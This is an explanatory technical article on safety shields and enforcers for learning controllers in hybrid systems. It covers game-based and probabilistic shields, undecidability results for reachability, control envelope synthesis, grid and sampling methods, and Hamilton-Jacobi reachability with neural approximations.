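Enforcers for ordinary software can often wait until the last moment, because the forbidden event is itself a command that they can block. For example, if a program is about to open a forbidden file, the enforcer blocks the command. Such an enforcer is trace-based, meaning that it uses only the events so far to decide whether to block a command.

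An enforcer can replace a controller's commands, but it cannot directly block a collision. Once the vehicle is 10 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s, it will crash even if the enforcer replaces "accelerate" with "brake". The 2022 survey therefore describes enforcement for learning systems as a game. In each round, the controller chooses an action and the environment chooses one of the outcomes the model allows. The controller loses if the system ever enters a forbidden state. Treating the environment as an opponent ensures that the enforcer's plan works for every outcome in the model.

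Suppose the road may be slippery, so that full braking delivers anything from 2 to 4 m/s². A vehicle is 20 metres from an obstacle, moving at 10 m/s, and has not yet violated the safety requirement. On a dry road it would stop after 12.5 metres. But if braking delivers only 2 m/s², the vehicle needs 25 metres and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. The controller can therefore no longer guarantee safety at 20 metres, even if most real runs from there would end without a collision.

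This treatment can be very cautious, because it gives a freak gust of wind the same weight as an ordinary breeze. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) describe a probabilistic alternative. The shield permits an action if, with the safest possible choices afterwards, the probability of harm within a fixed number of steps would stay below a limit.

That assumption weakens the guarantee considerably. In the article's four-step example, one action is harmless and the other causes harm with probability 0.1, which is also the limit for the whole run. The shield allows the risky action at every step because the agent could choose the harmless one from then on. An agent that always takes the risky action therefore obeys the shield but comes to harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. A stricter shield would have to count the risks the agent has already taken, which is harder to compute and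 forbids more actions.

### What the guarantee depends on

Even the strictest enforcer can guarantee only what follows from its model. If the designer assumes that the brakes always slow the vehicle at 4 m/s² and they don't, the safety proof is still valid but doesn't apply to that vehicle. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shields typically require knowledge of the dynamics relevant to safety, which engineers seldom have.

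The enforcer also needs an accurate measurement of the current state. Suppose the vehicle's distance sensor reads two metres too high. At 10 m/s, the enforcer starts full braking when the sensor shows 12.5 metres, but the real gap is 10.5 metres, so the vehicle hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. A designer who knows that the error never exceeds two metres can subtract two metres from every reading. That correction doesn't help if a camera system fails to recognise the obstacle at all. A shield can keep a drone out of every state labelled "collision", as Könighofer and colleagues explain, but it can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

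The written rule may also miss part of what people care about. The rule for the vehicle forbids only hitting the obstacle, so an enforcer may brake hard with another car close behind. Tomashevskiy tested a filter whose rule limits the risk of each action, estimated from the distance to other vehicles. The filter divides the remaining risk budget by the number of steps left, so with 2 units and 40 steps left, it allows each action a risk of at most 0.05, or less in dense traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, it reduced the average collision rate of a learned policy from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The proof for the filter doesn't rule out collisions, because it covers only the estimated risk of each action and assumes that an acceptable alternative always exists.

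Proving in advance that a policy is safe depends on the model, the sensors and the rule, just as an enforcer does. Tests on the real machine can reveal errors in all three, so engineers who use an enforcer still need to run these tests. But they can test the brakes and the distance sensor instead of the policy, and those measurements remain useful after the policy changes, as long as the new policy keeps the machine within the conditions tested.

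## Can an algorithm find the least restrictive safe enforcer?

A little algebra is enough to find the least restrictive safe enforcer for the vehicle. No program can find the least restrictive enforcer for every hybrid system, or even for every one whose variables all change at constant rates between jumps. Programs can still compute safe enforcers, and for many systems they can find the least restrictive one.

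### Decidable and undecidable problems

In the theory of computation, a problem is a class of questions, such as "Is n a prime number?" for every whole number n. A problem is decidable if a single algorithm answers each question in the class correctly after finitely many steps, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists.

The classic undecidable problem is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops. A program that is still running after a year might stop later, or it might run forever.

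An argument that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936 rules out any cleverer method. Suppose a program H could always determine whether a program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that reads a program's text and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D runs forever if H's answer is "yes" and stops if the answer is "no". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong in both cases, so H can't exist.

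Researchers prove other problems undecidable by reduction. They describe a procedure that translates every program into an instance of the new problem with the same answer. An algorithm for the new problem would then also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

The translation is easier from a very simple computer, such as the two-counter machine in Mitra's lecture slides, *Reachability analysis*. Its two counters hold whole numbers from zero upwards, and its instructions can only add one, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter isn't zero. To multiply 2 by 3, Mitra's example program sets counter C to 2, then repeatedly adds 3 to counter D and subtracts 1 from C until C is zero, which leaves 6 in D. Marvin Minsky proved in 1967 that the halting problem is undecidable even for these machines.

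### Where reachability stops being decidable

A hybrid system is safe if no run can reach an unsafe state, so proving safety means answering a reachability question. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) investigated how complex the dynamics can get before such questions become undecidable.

The simplest case is the timed automaton, whose only continuous variables are clocks. Every clock rises at rate 1, a jump may reset it to zero, and guards compare clocks with fixed numbers. Clocks can take infinitely many values, but if the fixed numbers are whole, a search only needs to track the whole part of each clock's value, whether its fractional part is zero, and the order of the fractional parts. Once a clock passes the largest number in any guard, its exact value no longer matters. This leaves finitely many cases to search, and Alur and Dill proved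 in 1994 that reachability for timed automata is decidable.

In a rectangular automaton, each variable may change at any rate within a fixed interval, and the interval may differ between modes. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level falls at 2 to 4 centimetres per second in one valve position and rises at 1 to 3 in the other. Reachability remains decidable if the automaton is initialized, meaning that whenever a jump changes a variable's interval of rates, it also resets the variable to a value that doesn't depend on the old one.

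The algorithm replaces each variable with two others, which track its lowest and highest possible values, and then rescales them so that they increase at the same rate as a clock. This turns an automaton with n variables into a timed automaton with 2n + 1 variables. The algorithm works in polynomial space, so its memory use grows no faster than a fixed power of the automaton's size, although its running time may grow exponentially.

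Physical quantities rarely get a fresh value at a jump. When the vehicle switches from accelerating to braking, its speed stops rising at 2 m/s² and starts falling at 4 m/s², but it falls from whatever speed the vehicle had reached. (The gap doesn't fit the rectangular model at all, because its rate of change depends on another variable, the speed.)

Henzinger and colleagues proved that adding a single variable like the vehicle's speed to timed automata makes reachability undecidable. The variable switches between two rates and keeps its value at the switch. For any two different rates, no algorithm can decide reachability for all such automata. If the rates are 1 and 0, the variable is a stopwatch. The result holds even if every variable stays within fixed bounds, there is only one initial state, and a jump can only reset a variable to zero or leave it unchanged.

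### How clocks and a stopwatch imitate a computer

The proof translates a two-counter machine into an automaton with five clocks and one stopwatch. A clock c represents the first counter. If the counter holds u, the clock has the value

c = 2^(1−u),

so the counter values 0, 1, 2 and 3 become the clock values 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Subtracting one from the counter doubles the clock value, and adding one halves it. A second clock represents the other counter in the same way.

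The clocks always advance, so the automaton works in rounds of four time units. Each clock resets to zero when it reaches 4, so it ends the round with the value it had at the start. A separate clock, a, marks the start and end of each round.

Suppose c has the value x at the start of a round. The automaton doubles it with the stopwatch z in three rounds:

1. It resets z to zero at the moment when c restarts. From then on the two run together, so both equal x at the end of the round.
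2. It stops z at the start of the next round and starts it again when c reaches 4, which happens after 4 − x time units. The round has x units left, so z ends at x + x = 2x.
3. It copies z back into c, by resetting c at the moment when z restarts.

For example, if the counter holds 2, x is 1/2. The stopwatch stays at 1/2 for 3.5 time units, then runs for the remaining 0.5 and ends at 1, which represents a counter value of 1.

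To halve c, the automaton guesses the result and checks it. It may reset a spare clock b at any moment, so a run can give b any value. It then doubles b into another spare clock and continues only if the result equals c, which it tests by allowing that clock and c to restart only at the same moment. If they are equal, b is exactly half of c, and the automaton copies b into c. A run that guesses wrong gets stuck, but this doesn't affect reachability, because the target counts as reachable if at least one run reaches it.

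Each line of the counter machine's program becomes a group of modes, and the line where the machine halts becomes a mode of its own. The automaton can reach that mode if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that decided reachability for all such automata would therefore solve the halting problem.

In Mitra's multiplication example, the clock for D ends at 2^(1−6) = 1/32. A larger result would give a smaller clock value, but never zero, so every possible counter value can be encoded as a number between 0 and 2. Henzinger and colleagues point out that their proof relies on the density of the continuum (there are always more values between any two), not its infinite extent. A vehicle on a short test track is therefore no easier to analyse in principle than one on an endless road.

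### What this means for enforcers

Könighofer and colleagues state in their 2022 survey that maximally permissive enforcement is undecidable in general because many verification problems for hybrid systems are undecidable. The example of a machine that makes only one decision shows why.

Suppose a machine is parked and its controller can choose between "stay parked" and "start". Staying parked is always safe. Starting runs one of the automata described above, with its halting mode marked as unsafe. After that, the controller has no choices, and the environment determines everything the automaton leaves open, such as the value of b. A maximally permissive enforcer must permit "start" if no run can reach the unsafe mode and forbid it otherwise. A program that could compute such an enforcer for every machine of this kind would therefore decide reachability for these automata, which is undecidable,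 so no such program exists.

A safe enforcer is still easy to find, because forbidding "start" is safe for all these machines. Undecidability rules out only a general method for finding the most permissive enforcer.

Henzinger and colleagues describe a procedure called symbolic execution, which computes all states that the automaton can reach in one step, then in two, and so on. If an unsafe state is reachable, the procedure eventually finds it. If none is, the procedure may stop finding new states, which proves the system safe, or it may run forever. Engineers have successfully applied HyTech, a tool that uses this procedure, to practical examples.

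A designer can give the procedure a deadline and permit "start" only if it has proved the system safe by then. This makes the enforcer safe but sometimes more restrictive than necessary. Every method that always finishes and never permits an unsafe start must forbid "start" for some safe machines. There must be infinitely many such machines, because a programmer could correct a finite number of mistakes by listing the exceptions.

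The result also does not rule out analyzing a particular machine. The braking vehicle falls outside the decidable classes described above, but its maximally permissive enforcer can be found by integrating its motion twice.

### Would noise or limited precision help?

The proof requires more precision than any real clock has. To store the number 100, the clock c has to hold the value 2^(−99), and the slightest disturbance would ruin the computation. Henzinger and Raskin write in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000) that this fragility had led researchers to conjecture that a slightly fuzzy model would avoid undecidability.

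Henzinger and Raskin disproved the conjecture for rectangular automata. They considered automata that can't distinguish between runs whose events occur at sufficiently similar times, and they found a new encoding that tolerates small errors. A counter value no longer corresponds to an exact number. Two events mark the ends of a slot, at distances d₁ and d₂ from a reference event. After the machine adds one to the counter, the new slot, from d₃ to d₄, has to satisfy

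d₁/2 < d₃ < d₄ < d₂/2.

If the slot for zero runs from 0.6 to 0.9, the slot for one may lie anywhere strictly between 0.3 and 0.45. No event has to occur at an exact time. The slots become narrower as the computation continues, but because time is dense, another slot always fits. Reachability therefore remains undecidable even if every guard and every rate allows some variation.

The objection does hold if someone fixes the precision in advance. In Henzinger and Raskin's model, every halting run tolerates some timing error, but the amount may depend on the run, and longer computations may tolerate less. If the model instead rounds every value to a fixed precision, reachability becomes decidable in many cases, because bounded variables then have only finitely many values. There may still be far too many combinations to search. For example, six variables between 0 and 4, rounded to a thousandth,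 have about 4 × 10²¹ combinations. Grid methods, which the next section explains, also divide the state space into finitely many pieces, but they must account for everything that can happen within each piece.

Some undecidability results do depend on exact numbers. *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999) shows that reachability for timed automata becomes undecidable if the guards may use both 1 and √2 as constants, rather than only rational numbers. No measurement could distinguish √2 from a close enough rational number, so an engineer loses nothing by using the rational number.

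Another approach is to accept an approximate answer. *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) presents an algorithm for statements about real numbers whose variables all have bounded ranges. The algorithm returns one of two verdicts: the statement is true, or a version stricter by a chosen amount δ is false. When both verdicts are correct, it may return either.

Suppose the statement is that the vehicle, braking from 10 m/s, stops before the obstacle, and let δ be 10 centimetres. If the gap is 13 metres, the algorithm must confirm the statement, because the vehicle stops half a metre short of the obstacle. If the gap is 12.4 metres, it must return the other verdict. Between 12.5 and 12.6 metres, it may return either. An enforcer that permits an action only when the algorithm confirms that it is safe therefore never permits an action that is unsafe in the model, and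 the gap it requires is at most 10 centimetres larger than necessary. The method needs bounded ranges, so to use it on a hybrid system, the engineer has to limit both the length of a run and the number of jumps in it.

### Simpler models

If an engineer can describe a system with clocks alone, a decidable method may be enough. Goorden, Larsen and colleagues applied this idea to a pond near Aarhus, Denmark, in *Learning Safe and Optimal Control Strategies for Storm Water Detention Ponds* (2021). The pond collects rainwater from streets and roofs and releases it into a stream. It must not overflow, but should stay fairly full so that more dirt settles before the water leaves. Once an hour, the controller can set the outlet valve to one of three positions. The forecast contains five showers over three days, and the time, length and intensity of each shower may differ from the forecast by about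 10 percent.

The valve and the weather change modes only at times that clocks determine. The researchers' software, Uppaal Stratego, first simplifies the model to a timed game in which the controller sets the valve and the weather is an opponent that controls when it rains. This step ignores how likely each kind of weather is. Because a timed game has only finitely many essentially different situations, an algorithm can work out which valve positions are safe in each and compute a maximally permissive strategy. A reinforcement learner then uses the weather probabilities to choose among the permitted positions.

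The researchers simulated the pond with a maximum level of 300 centimetres. When the water started at 100 centimetres, the existing fixed outlet let the pond overflow in one of ten runs. The learned strategy prevented overflows by keeping the pond emptier, which raised the penalty for poor settling by 22 percent. When the water started at zero, the learned strategy lowered that penalty by 18 percent. At a starting level of 150 centimetres, the software found no safe strategy.

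These simulations are weaker evidence for the two-step method than they seem, because Goorden and colleagues built the ban on overflowing into the learning step instead of computing the safe strategy separately. A safe strategy may therefore exist at 150 centimetres even though the learner didn't find one.

An engineer can also simplify the learner's choices. Könighofer and colleagues cite work by Perkins and Barto in which the learner switches between complete control laws instead of choosing individual actions. The control laws are known to be safe in any order, so the system needs no further enforcement, but the learner can only do what at least one of them would do.

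### Limiting the time or the number of switches

A time limit makes many reachability questions easier. In the stopwatch construction, each addition or subtraction takes at least one round of four time units. If the unit is a second, the automaton can complete at most 900 of these operations in an hour, so an algorithm can try them out.

However, a system can be safe for the whole period and still be bound to crash afterwards, like the vehicle 10 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s. A time limit is therefore useful to an enforcer only if the system ends the period in a state from which it can stay safe forever.

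*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to compute enforcers as formulas. An engineer supplies the possible actions, the differential equations and the safety property, but leaves blank the conditions under which the controller may use each action. The algorithm fills these in. The result is a control envelope, a rule for which actions an enforcer should permit in each state.

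One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point, and its equations are the same as the vehicle's. The controller makes a new decision at least once every T seconds. The largest safe set always exists, and the researchers can define it in logic as the set of states from which the controller wins a game against the environment. But that game has an unlimited number of rounds, so calculating the winner round by round would never end.

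The algorithm makes the game harder for the controller by allowing it only one action, which it must use forever. The rounds then merge into a single continuous motion that the algorithm can solve. For the vehicle, braking forever is safe if d > v²/(2B). The controller may accelerate if the vehicle will still satisfy this condition T seconds later, when the gap has shrunk by vT + AT²/2 and the speed has risen to v + AT. This gives the condition

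d > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B).

At 10 m/s, with a decision every half second, the vehicle may accelerate only if the gap is more than about 20.4 metres. The formula holds for all positive values of A, B and T, so the engineer doesn't have to rerun the algorithm for a vehicle with weaker brakes.

Taking options away from the controller can only shrink the set of states from which it wins, so the result is always safe. For the vehicle, the result is also maximally permissive, because no other action prevents a crash that braking can't. One action isn't always enough, though. Kabra and colleagues describe a robot that can only move left or down through an L-shaped corridor. From the horizontal part, it has to move left until it reaches the corner and then turn down, since either action alone would eventually take it into a wall. The algorithm therefore also considers plans that switch actions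 once, twice and so on, up to a chosen limit. With one switch, it finds that the horizontal part is safe if the robot can't travel the full width of the corridor between two decisions, since otherwise the robot might miss the turn.

To check whether an envelope is maximally permissive, the researchers also look for states from which the environment can force a violation. If every state is either in the safe set or in this losing set, the safe set can't be any larger. The algorithm took between 14 and 49 seconds on each of eight small control problems, and the researchers confirmed by hand that six of the envelopes were maximally permissive. In the other two problems, the algorithm had to approximate because the differential equations had no solutions it could use directly.

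Some systems have to keep switching forever. For example, a car that can't slow down on a circular track has to keep steering to stay on it, so no plan with a limited number of switches is safe. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to such systems. Its algorithm guesses a condition that should remain true however often the system repeats its loop, and checks the guess. A poor guess may make the envelope conservative or leave the algorithm without an answer, but the check prevents an unsafe envelope. The algorithm can compute winning states for both the controller and the environment, and comparing the two sets shows whether any states are missing.

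It solved five new problems that the 2023 algorithm couldn't handle, taking 21 to 233 seconds for each. The problems include a track that requires endless switching and a car following another that may brake suddenly. The researchers favored interesting control decisions over complicated dynamics, because the algebra soon becomes too slow. Eliminating a phrase such as "for all times t" from a formula can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the formula's complexity.

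On 25 randomly generated problems in which a quadcopter had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, the newer algorithm found envelopes for 17 and ran out of time on the other eight. An older tool called NYCS solved all 25. But NYCS requires a numeric value for every parameter, so an engineer must rerun it whenever a parameter such as braking strength changes.

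## How is a safe set computed when states form a continuum?

The vehicle's safe set has a short formula, but most machines' safe sets don't, so engineers compute them numerically. A program can't check states one by one, because even a short stretch of road contains infinitely many combinations of gap and speed. Instead, it can divide the states into finitely many cells and check those, or compute a function that is negative everywhere outside the safe set. Both approaches work well for systems with few variables, but each additional variable requires much more computation.

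### Deleting cells

Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, describe the standard grid method:

1. Cut the state space into rectangular cells. One cell for the vehicle might contain all gaps from 15 to 16 metres combined with all speeds from 10 to 11 m/s.
2. For each cell and each action, list every cell the system might be in at the next decision.
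3. Delete every cell that contains an unsafe state.
4. Delete every cell in which each action might lead to a deleted cell. Repeat this step until there is nothing left to delete.

Write C →a C′ if action a can take some state in cell C to some state in cell C′, and let S₀ be the set of cells without unsafe states. The cells that remain at the end are the largest set S for which

S = S₀ ∩ { C : there is an action a such that every C′ with C →a C′ is in S }.

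This is called a fixed-point formula because applying the right-hand side to S gives S again. It describes a game in which the controller chooses the action and the environment chooses the next cell. The loop always ends because there are finitely many cells and each pass deletes at least one. The shield then permits an action in a cell only if the action can't lead to a deleted cell.

Suppose the vehicle makes a decision every half second, and the cells are so small that their size doesn't matter. Braking from 10 m/s, it covers 4.5 metres in the first half second, so the first pass deletes all states at 10 m/s with a gap below 4.5 metres. It would cover another 3.5 metres in the next half second, so the second pass raises the limit to 8 metres. Three more passes raise it to 10.5, 12 and 12.5 metres. The vehicle has then come to rest, so the limit stays at 12.5 metres, which is the stopping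 distance, computed without using the formula for it.

### What the cells cost

Each cell covers a range of states, and the method can keep a cell only if every state in it is safe. The cell with gaps from 15 to 16 metres and speeds from 10 to 11 m/s includes a vehicle that is 15 metres away and moving at almost 11 m/s. That vehicle needs about 15.1 metres to stop, so the method has to delete the whole cell. A vehicle moving at exactly 10 m/s therefore needs a gap of 16 metres, although it can stop in 12.5. This gap only covers braking, so it has to be larger still before the enforcer can let the vehicle accelerate until the next decision.

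A coarse grid can leave no safe cells. Suppose the slowest cells contain all speeds from 0 to 1 m/s. A stopped vehicle is then in the same cell as one moving at 0.9 m/s, so the method must assume that the stopped vehicle might still creep forward after every decision. The deletions spread backwards from the obstacle until every cell is gone. Giving standstill its own cell prevents this, and with half-second decisions the loop then ends at the 16 metres calculated above. With cells a tenth as wide in both dimensions, it ends at 13.1 metres, but the grid has 100 times as many cells.

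Corsi and colleagues call the method sound but incomplete. Any shield it finds is safe in the model, but it may find none even when a safe controller exists. The shield is maximally permissive only for the grid used, since a finer grid might permit more actions.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, which researchers call the curse of dimensionality. With 100 cells per dimension, the vehicle's two variables need 10⁴ cells, a six-variable system needs 10¹², and a quadrotor with 12 variables needs 10²⁴. At a million cells per second, one pass through the grid would take a hundredth of a second for the vehicle, 12 days for the six-variable system, and about 32 billion years for the quadrotor.

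The calculation also has to be repeated if the safety rule changes, for example when a robot discovers a new obstacle. To save time, Corsi and colleagues compute a shield for each possible obstacle in advance. During operation, their method combines the relevant shields into one that permits only the actions they all permit. But two shields may have no action in common, such as when one permits only braking because of a wall ahead and the other only accelerating because of a truck behind. The deletion loop therefore has to run again on the combined shield. In tests with a simulated robot, this method was up to five times as fast as starting over, but each update still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and a vehicle moving at 10 m/s can travel many metres in that time.

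### Sampling or over-approximation?

The second step of the grid method, listing the cells an action can lead to, is difficult because it requires answering a reachability question for every cell and action about what can happen within one decision period. For the bouncing-ball game, Brorholt and colleagues point out that an algorithm can answer these questions exactly, but its running time may grow doubly exponentially. If the dynamics include functions such as sines, the questions can become undecidable.

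One solution is to over-approximate the set of states reachable from each cell. The shield may then block some safe actions, but it can't allow an unsafe one.

The other solution is to sample a few evenly spaced points in each cell, simulate one decision period from each point, and record the cells in which the simulations end. With n points per dimension and k dimensions, this takes nᵏ simulations for each cell and action. If the outcome is partly random, the program can sample the random effects too, or use their worst value, such as the bounce that takes the most speed from the ball. Sampling is fast and needs only a simulator, but it can miss a cell that the system reaches only from states between the sample points.

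Brorholt and colleagues tried both sampling and over-approximation on the bouncing ball. They used square cells with sides of 0.02 or 0.01, in metres for height and metres per second for speed, which gives about 900,000 or 3.6 million cells. For the over-approximations they used JuliaReach, a reachability tool that follows the ball's motion in small time steps. They tested each sampled shield on a million games.

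| Cell size | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling, 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Sampling, 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | Sampling, 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Starting state classed as unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

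On the finer grid, over-approximation took about 130 times as long as sampling with four points. With the larger time step, it overestimated the sets so much that no safe strategy seemed to exist from the start of the game. The same happened with cells of 0.02, where sampling with four points took only about two minutes. The two finished shields for the finer grid permitted nearly the same actions, but JuliaReach's was slightly more cautious. The bouncing ball is also a favourable case for over-approximation, because its equations of motion are linear between bounces.

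### Two kinds of guarantee

"Safe by construction" means that the ball can never come to rest in the model, whatever the learner does and however the random bounces turn out. This guarantee requires no test runs, but it assumes that the model is right and that the tool has no bugs.

The sampled shields are only statistically safe. If a million runs produce no failures, we can be 99 percent confident that fewer than about one run in 200,000 fails. For the bouncing ball, Brorholt and colleagues report a limit of one in a million, but a shield with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 percent chance of completing a million runs without a failure. Each run is a two-minute game, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of about one every nine months of continuous play.

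The result also depends on which agent was used. Brorholt and colleagues used one that chose randomly among the permitted actions, because a trained agent might have learned to avoid danger and so tested the shield less. But if the shield wrongly permits an action that saves many hits, a trained agent will learn to favor it and may take it far more often than the random agent did.

Sampling works as well as it does partly because most missed transitions are harmless. If the samples miss one of an action's transitions from a cell to a deleted cell, the shield still blocks the action as long as another sample of it from the same cell ends in a deleted cell.

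A shield can pass the test even if the grid calculation behind it is wrong, as happened with a voltage converter whose controller has to keep the output within half a volt of 15 volts. With cells of 0.05 and two points per dimension, sampling produced a shield in 41 seconds, and it never failed in a million test runs. With three or four points on the same grid, the program found no safe strategy from the starting state. The first calculation had produced a shield only because it missed transitions that the extra samples found. That shield may still be safe on the converter itself, since the grid exaggerates the danger, but the calculation is no evidence that it is. With cells of 0.02, the program found a shield whether it used two, three or four points.

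### Smaller tables and better coordinates

Shields are large tables, which is a problem for the small computers built into machines. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes shields by sampling and then compresses them. Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so the tool merges them into larger rectangles and stores the result as a decision tree, a sequence of questions such as "is the speed below 3?". For the bouncing ball, this reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions in less than a minute.

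The compressed shield permits exactly the same actions as the large one in every state. But the program has to compute the large shield first, so compression doesn't help with the curse of dimensionality. The tool also checks random effects less thoroughly than the 2023 method. It samples random outcomes from the simulator instead of searching systematically for the worst one, so it may miss rare events. The researchers found no failures in 10,000 test runs for each of four systems, which supports only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 0.05 percent per run.

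A change of coordinates can reduce the computation further. One version of the bouncing-ball example replaced the ball's height p with its energy per kilogram, 9.81p + v²/2. The tool then needed only 1,300 cells and five seconds, and the compressed shield had 79 regions. Energy is a good coordinate because it stays constant while the ball is in the air. In a grid of heights and speeds, a flying ball moves diagonally across the cells, and each step adds to the uncertainty about where it is.

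The vehicle has a similar coordinate, the margin m = d − v²/(2B), which stays constant while the vehicle brakes. In a grid of margins and speeds, a braking vehicle stays in the same row, so every cell with a margin of zero or more remains in the safe set. The required gap at 10 m/s is then exactly 12.5 metres, however coarse the grid. But the engineer has to know nearly the whole safe set in advance to choose this coordinate.

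### A number for every state

The grid method only records whether a cell is safe. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a number for every state that also shows by how much. It starts with a function h that is negative exactly in the unsafe states. For the vehicle, h can simply be the gap d. The value function V then gives the smallest h that will occur from now until a chosen end time t_end, if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

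V(x, t) = max over controls, min over disturbances, of the smallest h(x(τ)) for τ between t and t_end.

*A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) uses the version without disturbances, in which some way of controlling the system keeps it safe until t_end if and only if V is zero or more. For the version with disturbances, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) assume in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that the disturbance can respond instantly to the controller's choice. Real disturbances such as wind don't do this, but the assumption ensures that the guarantee covers the worst case.

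Borquez, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Controlled and Forced Transitions*, sketch how to derive an equation for V by looking at a very short time δ. The smallest h from now on is either the current h or the smallest h after time δ, whichever is lower. If g(x, u, w) is the rate at which the state changes under action u and disturbance w, then

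V(x, t) ≈ min{ h(x), max_u min_w V(x + g(x, u, w)·δ, t + δ) }.

This is the deletion loop again, with a number in place of a yes or no. For small δ, the value after the step is approximately V + δ·(∂V/∂t + ∇V·g), where ∇V contains the slopes of V in each direction of the state space. Subtracting V from both sides gives

min{ h(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max_u min_w ∇V·g(x, u, w) } = 0,

with V = h at t_end. A program solves this equation backwards from t_end.

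For the vehicle, the controller's best option is to brake at once, so the smallest gap is the one left when the vehicle stops. If it stops by t_end, V = d − v²/(2B), which is the margin m.

This V solves the equation. The margin stays constant during braking and shrinks during acceleration, so the larger of the two rates is zero. The other term, h − V, equals v²/(2B), which is never negative, so the smaller of the two terms is zero, as required.

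At 10 m/s and a gap of 10 metres, V is −2.5, because the vehicle would need another 2.5 metres to stop. But if t_end is only one second away, V is +2, because a braking vehicle covers 8 metres in that second. So t_end must be late enough that making it later would not change V. On the slippery road described earlier, the minimum over disturbances occurs at the weakest braking, 2 m/s², and V becomes d − v²/4.

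An enforcer can read both the safe set and the rescue action from V. While V is positive, the learner may take any action. When V reaches zero, the enforcer applies the action that maximises ∇V·g, which for the vehicle is full braking. Bansal and colleagues credit the method with handling nonlinear dynamics, bounded disturbances and safe sets of any shape. Control barrier functions, which a later section explains, also use the sign of a function but intervene more gradually.

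Borquez and colleagues extended the method to hybrid systems by computing one value function per mode. After each time step, their algorithm compares the value of staying in a mode with the values after every possible jump. They used it to find the positions from which a simulated one-legged robot with four continuous variables can jump onto a platform within 0.8 seconds. The calculation took 7.5 minutes on a laptop processor.

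### The same exponential cost

A computer can't store V for infinitely many states, so the usual programs compute it at the points of a grid. A grid with M points in each of n dimensions has Mⁿ points. Borquez and colleagues calculate that the computation their algorithm requires grows linearly with the time horizon, quadratically with the number of modes, and exponentially with the number of continuous variables.

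The jumping robot's grid had 51 × 31 × 21 × 21 points, or about 700,000. Adding two variables with 21 points each would increase the computation time from 7.5 minutes to more than two days, and a system with 12 variables would take over half a million years. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), this growth is why the classical method is still limited to systems with few variables.

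The result is also approximate. Borquez and colleagues note that an exact answer might require an infinitely fine grid and infinitely short time steps. Near the edge of the safe set, where V is close to zero, a small numerical error can change the sign of V and make an unsafe state look safe. An engineer can guard against this by requiring V to stay above a small positive number, which makes the enforcer somewhat conservative.

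Some systems can be split into smaller groups of variables. With 100 points per dimension, splitting a six-variable system into two groups of three replaces one grid of 10¹² points with two grids of a million points each. Bansal and colleagues describe exact solutions obtained this way for quadrotor models with six and ten variables. The groups may share some variables or controls. If they interact in more complicated ways, an engineer can treat one group's effect on the other as a disturbance. The result is still safe but more conservative, because the calculation assumes the first group always moves in the worst possible way for the second.

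### Replacing the grid with a neural network

Neural networks can approximate V without a grid. In a method called DeepReach, a network takes a state and a time and returns an estimate of V. The training program picks states at random, inserts the network's output and its slopes into the equation for V, and adjusts the network to bring the result closer to zero. It therefore doesn't need to know any correct values in advance. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses a version that writes the estimate as

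V(x, t) = h(x) + (t_end − t)·N(x, t),

where N is the network. At t_end the second term vanishes, so the estimate is exactly right there, and training works backwards from that time.

Using a network means losing certainty about any particular state. The network may satisfy the equation almost perfectly on average, yet its output may still have the wrong sign in a region that training rarely sampled. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) reports that training on the equation alone remains difficult. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) warn that learned approximations can produce overly optimistic safe sets.

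*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids using the network's slopes, which are hard to learn accurately. It uses the step-by-step formula for V and finds the best action by comparing the network's values for the states that extreme actions lead to. For the vehicle, this would mean comparing the value after braking with the value after accelerating. The method also divides the time horizon into windows and trains on them from last to first, finishing each before starting the next, so that each network learns from one that no longer changes.

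One test used a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables that had to fly through a gate. A grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10²⁶ points, but training took about an hour. Among the starting states from which the learned policy crashed or broke a speed limit, the network classed only 0.14 percent as safe. But the policy failed from about 95 percent of all starting states, mostly because no control input could have prevented failure, so roughly one in 30 of the states classed as safe led to failure. The network also classed as unsafe about a fifth of the states from which the policy succeeded.

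Feng and colleagues therefore checked the learned set afterwards, using a technique from *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023). The technique discards states whose estimated V is too close to zero and tests randomly chosen states from the rest. The check reduced the set from 3.73 to 3.65 percent of all states. With extremely high confidence, at most 1 percent of this certified set leads to a violation.

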